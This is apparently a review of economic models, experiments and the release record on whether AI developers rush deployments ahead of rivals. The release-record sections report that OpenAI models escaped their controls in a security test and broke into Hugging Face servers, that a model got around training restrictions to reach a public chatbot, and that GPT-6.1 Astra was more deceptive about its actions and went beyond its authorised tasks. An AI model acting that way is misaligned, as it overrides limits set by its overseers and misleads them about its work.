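Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies the same reasoning to the date of deployment. Two countries are each waiting to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, the system is safe with probability π, and a safe system is worth V. The follower gets a share S of that value. An unsafe system costs each country D, whichever deployed it. The payoffs are

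Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A disaster does a country the same harm, D, whether it leads or follows, so D cancels out when the country compares the two. It prefers to lead once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. Leading has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values of V the "suicide region".

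Suppose deployment costs the leader 10 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the leader gains V and the follower gets nothing. If it isn't, each country loses 100. A country then prefers leading to following if V is above 12.5, but it expects a net gain from leading only if V is above 37.5. If V is 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each country would rather lead.

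A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's system would be only 70% safe, preventing the rival's deployment is worth another 10, so it would deploy for any positive V. In this case, a larger D makes the country hurry more, because it has more to fear from its rival.

The size of the disaster cancels out only if a rival is certain to deploy while Alder waits. Tan compares deploying with watching a rival deploy an equally dangerous system, but both developers may be able to hold off for a while. Suppose that more testing would raise the chance of a safe system from 80% to 90%, and that waiting would cut Alder's expected loss from 14 to 2 if Birch also held off. Alder should then wait unless it puts the chance of Birch deploying in the meantime above two-thirds. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000, that threshold would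 rise to 94%.

Tan suggests that leaders should pay privately for the damage or share the prize with followers. With an equal split, neither country has a reason to be first. In the example, making the leader liable for a further 100 would raise the point at which it deploys from 12.5 to 37.5. Tan's formula for the minimum liability gives zero when the follower gets nothing, which is inconsistent with the rest of the model. Tan also argues, without a formal derivation, that reliable monitoring would calm a race while rivals were far from deployment but could start a rush when they were close to it.

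### When rivals can see and respond

In models where players choose their safety once, Alder cannot react to what Birch does. If Alder can react, visibility may help both hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

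If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is high, keeping to that pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose racing increases a firm's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and reduces its rival's profits at a rate of 10%, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. If being ahead of safety carries a 6% annual risk of disaster, then under their formula both firms can sustain restraint only when the lag is shorter than about ten and a half months. At a risk of 7.5%, the limit rises to two years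 and eight months.

Expected disclosure slows development here, because a firm knows that its rival will eventually discover any cheating and start to race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams could use information only to judge how much safety they had to give up, not to support a threat to retaliate.

Detecting a rival's decision to stop more quickly does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, each firm chooses when to stop developing for good, and its rival notices only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, both firms may race until a disaster occurs. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is intermediate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Making detection even faster restores the equilibrium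 in which both stop early.

Publishing the research itself could remove the contest between laboratories. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each would also face all the danger that its own research added, because its findings would also advance its rivals. All three would then slow to the pace they would have agreed on.

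In Gan's example, the most dangerous stage of development lasts 18 months in a race and 69 months under a common rule. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition to match it, so the figures are not forecasts. Publishing failed tests makes firms invest sooner in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, but those firms still have a prize to win. In Gan's model, publishing every advance immediately slows the race because it removes the lead that companies are competing for. Gan notes, however, that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

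### Learning from rivals

The models differ in whether players choose a release date and whether they expect rivals to reveal anything.

| Model | What players choose | Is there a choice of release date? | Do players expect a disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety | No | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety | No | No |
| Stafford and colleagues | When to deploy and which version | Yes | A rival's deployment |
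| Polborn | Restrictions | No | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed and safety | Only through speed | No |
| Tan | When to deploy | Yes | A rival's deployment |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed at every moment | Only through speed | A rival's progress, after a lag |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop | No | A rival's decision to stop |
| Gan | Share of computing for research | Only through speed | Only if laboratories publish their findings |

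The models of Stafford and colleagues and of Tan come closest to strict preemption, because their players choose when to deploy. None of the results in the table depends on the strict encouragement effect.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe the bandit models of Bolton and Harris and of Keller and colleagues, which are used to study the encouragement effect, as the closest formal relatives of their own model, because players in all of them continuously adjust their effort. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model already know how dangerous each level of capability is, so they can't learn about the risk from each other.

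Choi and colleagues' model of AI deployment combines competition with learning, so it includes both preemption and free-riding. It leaves out strict encouragement because once Alder has deployed, it knows whether its system is safe and has nothing left to learn from Birch.

A model with all three motives would need releases that leave some doubt, as in Keller and Rady's work, and a reward for being first. Its results would also depend on who is harmed by a failure. In Keller and Rady's accident model, Alder is safe while Birch runs the trials. If a failure would be a disaster for both, Alder would still gain confidence from each accident-free month of Birch's trials, but it would be in as much danger as if it were running them itself. A shared disaster therefore reduces the value of encouraging a rival to experiment. It also reduces the benefit of free-riding, because waiting no longer keeps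 Alder safe.

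## What experiments and field studies find

The players in the models so far work out exactly what a rival's next trial is worth to them. Economists have tested whether people do anything similar by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of these games.

### Waiting for somebody else's result

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, came close to isolating the effect of an expected disclosure. Each of their 52 volunteers played 20 rounds of two periods each. In each period, two partners chose at the same time between a fixed sum and three draws from an urn, where each red ball drawn earned $5. The share of red balls was unknown. Both partners saw the results of any draws before choosing again with the same urn.

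The most informative choices are those of players whose fixed sum was $8. The draws paid $7.50 on average, so drawing in the first period cost these players 50 cents. By the paper's formulas, the information from that draw was worth $1.25 if the partner did not draw and 14 cents if the partner did. Each player knew the other's fixed sum and could guess what the other would do. Partners with a fixed sum of $4 drew 95% of the time, and those with $12 drew 2%.

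Players with $8 drew 47% of the time when their partner had $12 and 22% of the time when their partner had $4. They chose before seeing what their partner did, so the 25-percentage-point gap is a response to an expected disclosure. The gap is also clear evidence of free-riding.

In theory, these players should always have drawn when their partner had $12. Boyce and colleagues conclude that people undervalue information, and *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, a later account of the work, attributes part of the shortfall to decision error. The wrong choice cost only 75 cents at most, on average. The players also didn't know the odds of drawing a red ball, which may have made them cautious. Caution could explain why they drew too seldom, but not why the partner's fixed sum made such a difference.

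In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the exponential bandit model on 100 people in Sydney, who played in groups of two or three. Players could switch between the safe and risky arms every second, and a game lasted two minutes on average. In half of the groups, all members had risky arms of the same quality. In the other half, the qualities were independent, so a partner's results were useless for judging one's own risky arm.

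The theory predicts free-riding when the belief is between about 0.23 and 0.34 in pairs, and up to 0.36 in groups of three. In that range, players experimented about half the time if their partners' results were useful and 78% of the time if they were not. Useful results raised average earnings from 1,031 to 1,236 in pairs and from 981 to 1,420 in groups of three. When results were useful, exactly one member of a pair was experimenting 63% of the time before the first success, compared with 20% when they were useless.

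However, players with useful partners also experimented less at optimistic beliefs, where waiting has no advantage. In pairs, they experimented 68% of the time, compared with 90% for players without useful partners. The calculated free-riding in the theory therefore does not explain all of the reduction. Hoelzemann and Klein tested whether the reduction was larger at beliefs where waiting is advantageous, and found a significant difference only in pairs.

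Players saw their partners' choices and income throughout the game, so the experiment cannot show whether someone who switched to the safe arm was reacting to a partner's current trial or expecting the next one.

### Signs of encouragement

The strict encouragement effect needs at least three periods: one for a player's own trial, one for the partner's response and one in which the player can use the result. Boyce and colleagues' game has only two, so the effect could not arise.

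Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement at beliefs below the cut-off where a player experimenting alone should stop. In their longest game, pairs experimented 51% of the time at these beliefs when their results were useful to each other, and 66% when they were not. In groups of three, the figures were 33% and 76%. But the exponential model predicts no encouragement, so this result gives little information about technologies for which a success leaves some doubt. Players whose partners' results were useless should not have experimented at all at these beliefs, so people also persist for reasons outside the theory.

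Kwon's *Strategic Experimentation with Uniform Bandit* reports nearly the opposite. Kwon adapted the same model so that players could easily work out their beliefs. The median person playing alone produced almost exactly the predicted amount of information. People in groups tended to produce more than they did alone. This looks like encouragement, but the model includes no reason for it and predicts no such increase. Kwon rules out the explanation that players were punishing partners who shirked, because players' choices depended on the current belief and not on what others had done before.

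*Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect* (von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen, 2020) uses the term "encouragement effect" differently. Two players take turns searching for a treasure hidden in one of several places. Searching costs the searcher money, but both players benefit if either finds the treasure. If the first player searches one of three places without success, the second player's chance of finding the treasure rises from a third to a half, which encourages the second player to search.

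Across 13,760 decisions, von Essen and colleagues found strong support for an encouragement effect. People contributed more in a treasure search than in a game with the same payoffs but nothing to discover. The second player reacts to a search that has already happened. The first player may search because they expect this reaction, which is closer to the strict encouragement effect, but they hope for a share of the treasure and have no further use for the information.

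Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, varied whether people knew that their partner would see how much effort they put into an experiment. Both partners again shared the reward for a success. People put in more effort when their partner could see it. Theory predicts that they will instead try less hard at first, because a partner who sees a large effort fail will lose hope and do less later.

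This is a response to an expected disclosure, but of the player's own effort rather than a rival's result. Information does not seem to explain the effect, which was about as large when the partners worked on unrelated projects and could learn nothing from each other's failures. Brütt suggests that people were trying to set an example. A research team may respond to examples, but competing companies have less reason to, because they do not share the reward.

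### Racing against a visible rival

None of these games rewards a player for beating the other. Fernández Domingos and Han added a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people recruited online as heads of two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

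Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

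The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gamble, would predict their choices. The results supported neither. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant in the main regressions.

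They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if a rival had done so in the previous round. This association was weaker in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and it just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

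The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being a step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was significant only if the analysis accounted for the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship disappeared or reversed.

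These findings concern reactions to a rival's observed moves. Players chose without having seen the rival act only in the first round, and the researchers waited until after the game to ask what they had expected. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played alone. The game is closer to preemption than to encouragement, because players gain from being ahead and learn nothing useful from each other. However, they choose how fast to move, not when to release.

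### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Players with similar averages still played differently. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into just two, both of which began with Safe moves by both sides. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was a poor predictor for GPT-5-nano, whose choices followed its position in the race more closely. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest level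 of risk and almost never at the highest, whereas people's choices barely differed between 60% and 90% risk.

The models were also much easier to steer. Instructing a model to act as a very bold company executive instead of a very cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with Unsafe play.

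A model may also choose a move without keeping track of the game. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better, but these results make it risky to substitute language models for people in such experiments.

As in the human version, the models could see their rival's earlier moves, so the study mainly measures reactions to those moves. It shows how particular models play a short game under particular instructions, and the companies that built them may not behave the same way.

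### Drug companies, scientists and programmers

Field studies involve larger stakes and people who know their work, but researchers can seldom control what competitors expect. Krieger (2021) found that drug companies became more likely to abandon a project after a rival abandoned a similar one. A rival's exit gives the remaining companies a reason to continue, because it leaves them more of the market, but it also suggests that the shared approach may not work. The companies' response indicates that the bad news about the approach mattered more than the reduced competition.

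This is a reaction to a disclosure that has already happened. It supports one assumption behind free-riding, that companies learn from each other's failures, but it does not show that they delay their own trials to wait for such news.

Hill and Stein's field evidence is closer to preemption than to encouragement. They tested their model of rushed science on records of protein structures and found that scientists finished the most promising structures faster and to a lower standard. Scientists often don't know how far along their rivals are, so fear of being beaten is a more likely cause than a reaction to a rival's paper. But promising structures may also differ from others in ways that affect quality.

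Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) set the disclosure rules themselves in a contest on the programming platform TopCoder. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, 733 programmers signed up to write software for a genomics problem from Harvard Medical School. In one group, everyone could see each solution as soon as somebody submitted it. In another, solutions stayed secret until the end. A third group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second. Each group competed for $6,000.

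Immediate disclosure reduced the number of active participants by 26% and the number of submissions by 56%. Many people, including some who submitted nothing, studied others' solutions. The group with immediate disclosure tried fewer approaches but improved steadily by building on what worked, while the group that worked in secret put a lot of effort into weaker approaches.

The result reflects several motives. Programmers in the open group could free-ride by waiting for others' ideas, but they also knew that rivals could copy anything they submitted, which made submitting less rewarding. The result also mixes the effect of expecting disclosures with the effect of seeing them, because the programmers knew the rule in advance and then saw the disclosed solutions. There is no sign that expected disclosures made them hurry, but they had a fixed deadline and could not win by finishing first.

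### How to test the expectation itself

A direct test would change what people expect a rival to do while keeping everything they have seen the same. Suppose each player has a product that may be faulty, and each extra period of testing lowers the chance of a fault. A computer plays the rival, and the experimenter tells the player the rival's hazard rate, which is its chance of releasing in each period, such as 5% or 50%. The player then commits to a release date before the game starts, so that the experimenter learns the planned date even if the rival releases first, as a rival with a high hazard rate often will.

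To identify the motive, the experimenter would need to change the hazard and also control whether being first is rewarded, whether the rival's result is useful and whether the rival responds to the player.

| Motive | What changes between groups | What stays the same | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | The rival's hazard is 5% or 50% | Being first pays, and the rival's result is useless to the player | Earlier release at 50% |
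| Free-riding | The rival's hazard is 5% or 50% | Being first does not pay, and the rival's result is useful | Later release at 50% |
| Encouragement | The rival runs a trial only after the player's release, or never does | Being first does not pay, and the rival's result is useful | Earlier release if the rival responds |

The encouragement test also requires that a single result leave some doubt about the technology, and that the game have some chance of ending after each period, so that players prefer to have information sooner. Another version could hide the player's results from the rival to test Renault and colleagues' prediction that secrecy does not reduce experimentation.

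An experiment on whether haste is dangerous should record both the release date and the chance of a fault at release. Losses from faults could fall entirely on the player in some groups and partly on a charity in others. If players released equally faulty products regardless of how much the charity stood to lose, that would support the assumption that developers ignore harm to outsiders.

Such a test might need many participants. If about half the players release early in any case, an experimenter would need about 60 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points, the size that Boyce and colleagues found. A difference of 5 points would require nearly 1,600 in each group. Encouragement was often weak in the theoretical examples, so a small experiment that found none would not rule it out.

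The third TopCoder group suggests how to run a similar test in the field. Its members worked in secret during the first week, like the group that shared no solutions before the end. If the third group knew that disclosure would begin in the second week, any first-week difference between the two groups would be due to expectation alone.

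## What the release record of AI developers shows

No AI company has run the experiment just described on itself. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, lawsuits and the developer's own statements to find out whether a developer hurried a release because it expected one from a rival.

To tell a hurried release from one that merely came out near a rival's, it helps to ask what the developer knew of the rival's plans, whether it moved its own date, whether it tested less as a result, and how the company has responded. The answers may support different conclusions. A developer that has already finished testing can bring its date forward safely, and one with no rival in mind can still test too little.

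### ChatGPT and the chatbot that came later

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Journalists later reported that the company had been expecting a chatbot from Anthropic. If so, OpenAI was responding to the chance that Anthropic would release one at any given time, rather than to a known date. Anthropic did not open its chatbot, Claude, to the public until March 2023, so OpenAI could have waited three more months and still been first, unless ChatGPT's success changed Anthropic's plans.

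It is less clear that OpenAI moved its release date. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article saying that the company nearly didn't release ChatGPT at all. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told Forbes that nobody there had been "that enamored" of it, and Altman announced it as an "early demo" and a "research release". OpenAI seems to have expected little from the product, so it may have put a low value on the first-mover premium. No testing schedule that it could have shortened has come to light.

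OpenAI may also have released ChatGPT early because, as a small company, it had less money and reputation to lose than its larger competitors. This explanation does not require it to have expected a rival's release. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) reports that many observers believed Google and Meta already had tools at least as good but were holding them back for fear of causing offence. Large companies had become cautious after episodes such as Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which users easily prompted into making racist statements.

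In the release-timing formula, a company with less to lose finishes testing sooner, whatever it expects its rivals to do. A wish to release before rivals may have contributed to ChatGPT's timing, but there is little evidence that it did.

### GPT-4o, one day before Google's conference

The evidence is much better for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI presented it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. As Metz and Ghaffary (2024) noted at the time in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*, Google was publicly expected to announce new AI there. OpenAI therefore knew when Google would make its disclosure, if not exactly what it would contain.

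The claim that OpenAI moved its own launch date comes from a lawsuit filed in August 2025 by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on the 14th. A complaint gives only one side's account, and the passage cites no document or witness for the original date.

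A second lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), adds little evidence that Altman rushed GPT-4o because of competition. It repeats the charge but supports it with an anonymous employee's remark that the Raine family had already quoted.

The evidence about testing is stronger because journalists gathered it a year before the Raine family sued. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people told the Washington Post that the safety team felt pressured to finish new tests for catastrophic risks in time for a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

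An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses such risks, partly confirmed this, saying that the team had completed all the tests but on a compressed schedule that was "not the best way to do it". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group had only limited time to analyse the results.

Neither article gives the length of testing OpenAI originally planned. The claim that the company replaced months of testing with one week comes from the complaint and from the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who told Time OpenAI "wanted to beat Google Gemini".

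OpenAI's spokeswoman Lindsey Held said in 2024 that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She also said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. In court, OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT and worked around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Edelson objected that this response ignored the evidence of a rushed launch, in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable. None of these statements addresses whether the launch date was moved.

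### What the haste may have cost

The Raine family point to figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-request tests, but scored 73.5% in tests that used whole conversations. The family infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single requests before releasing it.

If they are right, several more weeks of the same tests would not have revealed the weakness. Extra time would have helped only if the safety team had used it to devise better tests. It is plausible, though not certain, that the team would have done so, since a team with only one week is unlikely to rethink its methods.

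GPT-4o is still the clearest example of preemption in the record. The reward was probably attention, since a one-day lead can attract headlines but few customers. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's race, Google could not easily move its date, so OpenAI had no need to release GPT-4o more than a day ahead of Google.

OpenAI also disclosed GPT-4o before fully releasing it. Some paying customers got the text and image features on the first day, but the company only demonstrated the new voice conversations. It promised to release them within weeks, then postponed them until the autumn for more safety tests. A developer that mainly wants the headlines can preempt its rival with a demonstration and keep testing the product, as OpenAI did with voice but not with text and images.

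### Bringing releases forward after DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that unsettled investors in American technology companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it impressive and wrote on 28 January that "we will pull up some releases", according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* shows that R1 had come out the week before, so OpenAI was reacting to a rival's disclosure rather than anticipating one.

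Altman's post is unusually direct evidence that a competitor can change a release schedule. It does not show how much the schedule changed, because Altman did not name the models or give their original dates. He also did not mention testing.

R1 could also have made OpenAI expect DeepSeek's next model sooner. If OpenAI hurried a release for that reason, the release would count as preemption, even though an earlier disclosure had prompted it. Altman's words are equally consistent with this explanation and with a wish to catch up on price.

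Altman also described the new competitor as "invigorating", but that is encouragement only in the everyday sense.

### Side-by-side launches in 2026

The launches by Anthropic and OpenAI came within hours of each other on 22 September 2026, as they might in a race. But the report in The Straits Times contains no claim that either company knew the other's date, moved its own or shortened its tests. Nobody appears to have accused either company of rushing, so there is no denial to consider.

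The launches came days after Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development. The calls and the launches are compatible, so the timing doesn't by itself show hypocrisy. In the first example with Alder and Birch, both laboratories would be better off if both tested for longer, yet each would release today if it chose alone. The new models were also cheaper alternatives to systems that the companies already sold, and an executive might want to slow the most advanced research without delaying such models.

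Six days later, Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5, one day before OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI had similarly launched GPT-4o on the eve of Google's conference, but in that case people inside OpenAI described a squeezed schedule, and the plaintiffs allege that the date was moved. There is no comparable evidence about Sonnet 5.5, so it would be wrong to count it as a second case of preemption.

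November was even busier. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic on the 9th, Google on the 10th and OpenAI on the 17th, along with Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on the 16th and two more Google models on the 12th and 18th. TecAdmin writes that OpenAI "answered" its rivals, but its only evidence is the order of the dates.

OpenAI did respond to Anthropic in its publicity. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's eight-day-old Fable 5.2 and advertised a higher score on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. A company can add such a comparison to its announcement in a few days, so the comparison is not evidence that OpenAI moved the launch.

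### Why launches bunch together

A same-day launch in autumn 2026 is weak evidence of a race, because launches were frequent enough to coincide by chance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each launched models on roughly four of the 57 weekdays from 1 September to 18 November. If each company had picked four weekdays at random, there would have been a 26% chance that Anthropic and OpenAI shared at least one launch day, and a 60% chance that at least two of the three companies did.

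Shared causes make coincidences even more likely. Developers rely on the same few suppliers of advanced chips, and those that receive a new generation of chips together may finish training on them at about the same time. Conferences are also scheduled months ahead, and a company with one in late September has a reason to finish its products by then, even if its competitors have nothing planned.

Investors can create deadlines too. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it expected to go public within weeks. Both companies were also under pressure to earn a return on huge investments while competing with cheap Chinese models. That pressure is competitive, but it does not depend on what a particular rival will release next week.

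Security incidents over the summer may also have brought the September releases closer together by delaying OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their controls and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents, and both companies briefly paused work on new systems.

The release record depends heavily on what counts as a launch. Rediff reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made announcements on the same Wednesday at the start of September. Anthropic and Google launched new models, but OpenAI announced only that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached what OpenAI classes as a "critical" level of hacking ability. Counting these as three simultaneous releases would mistake a delayed model for evidence of haste.

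### Delays while rivals were releasing

OpenAI's delay of Astra is the best documented. When the company warned in August about Astra's hacking ability, it also stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. The company also reported pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and holding back larger training runs for Astra's successors for longer.

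A spokesperson gave the same reasons to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, saying the company took "extra time to make sure that what we're launching is safe". Neither statement mentions rivals. They also don't give the original release date, so the length of the delay can't be checked against them and is known only from OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models while it delayed Astra. When Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its competitors. OpenAI therefore accepted a plausible commercial cost by delaying, and it also limited access to Astra's strongest hacking features at launch.

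OpenAI's tests suggest that the work on safeguards helped. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. But these figures compare two different models, so they do not show how Astra would have performed without the extra weeks, which judging the delay requires.

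The delay does not prove that the pressure to be first was weak, either. In the earlier example, Alder tested for nearly three weeks longer when the harm it expected to bear rose from 200 to 800, but it still released with a residual harm of 50. OpenAI likewise changed its estimate of the harm a failure might cause after its discovery about Astra, so it could have delayed the model while fearing its rivals as much as before.

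### The model that OpenAI withdrew

GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger counter-evidence, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 and then cancelled the release altogether. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company announced the decision on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about its actions and had gone beyond its authorised tasks.

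Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off in which the new model was less likely to give up on hard tasks but, being more persistent, was also more likely to continue without permission.

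OpenAI cancelled the release at a commercially awkward time, on the day Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 and just before OpenAI's own conference, when a new model would have attracted the most attention. This shows that expected competition does not always decide release dates.

However, OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to avoid another failure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee would soon hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. On 20 September, another OpenAI model had got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A further accident would have harmed OpenAI far more than a year earlier, so *D* in the formula was larger.

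Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also a limited sacrifice for OpenAI. Customers already had a recent flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale since early September. OpenAI planned to train the cancelled model further for use in later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned.

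The known cases of rushed and delayed releases are not fair samples. Former employees and plaintiffs have reasons to publicise haste, particularly after something goes wrong, while companies have reasons to publicise their own restraint. The public may never learn of a rushed release that caused no visible accident, or of a short delay that the company found embarrassing. Counting the known cases would therefore reveal little about how often expected competition outweighs caution.

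### Preemption, signalling or encouragement

| Case | Did an expected rival release bring the date forward? | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Possibly | Preemption, or having little to lose |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Probably, although the direct evidence is an allegation | Preemption |
| OpenAI after DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Unknown, since R1 was already out | Reaction |
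| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September 2026 | Unknown | Preemption, shared causes or chance |
| Sonnet 5.5, 28 September 2026 | Unknown | Preemption, shared causes or chance |
| Flagship launches, November 2026 | Unknown | Preemption, reaction or shared causes |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | No, OpenAI delayed it | Avoiding harm |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No, OpenAI withdrew it | Avoiding harm |

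None of these cases shows the kind of signalling that Renault and colleagues describe, a bluff to keep rivals experimenting. OpenAI's August warning about Astra revealed to competitors how capable its next model was, but OpenAI said it published the warning to be open with the public and security experts. If it also had a commercial motive, it more likely hoped to keep customers from signing up with Anthropic than to spur Anthropic into more research.

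Altman made the statement closest to the encouragement effect at a conference in April 2025, and the Raine family quote it in their complaint. He said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by "deploying them to the world" and getting feedback while the stakes are fairly low. On this view, a release is an experiment, which is a reason to release early. But Altman was describing feedback from OpenAI's own deployments, not from its rivals'.

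There is little sign of free-riding either. Google and Meta could watch how the public received ChatGPT before releasing their own chatbots, but according to Axios, they had held back because they feared for their reputations, not because they planned to let someone else go first.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence against these less visible motives. Preemption can leave evidence, such as moved deadlines and angry safety staff. But a developer that released a little earlier, hoping to learn from its rivals' responses, or waited a little longer to watch them, would have broken no promise and given nobody a reason to leak.

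## Whether staged release removes the incentive to hurry

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice feature months before releasing it, which brought publicity without exposing many people to an unfinished feature. If a developer could always get the reward for being first without the risk of a full release, it would have less reason to cut its tests short.

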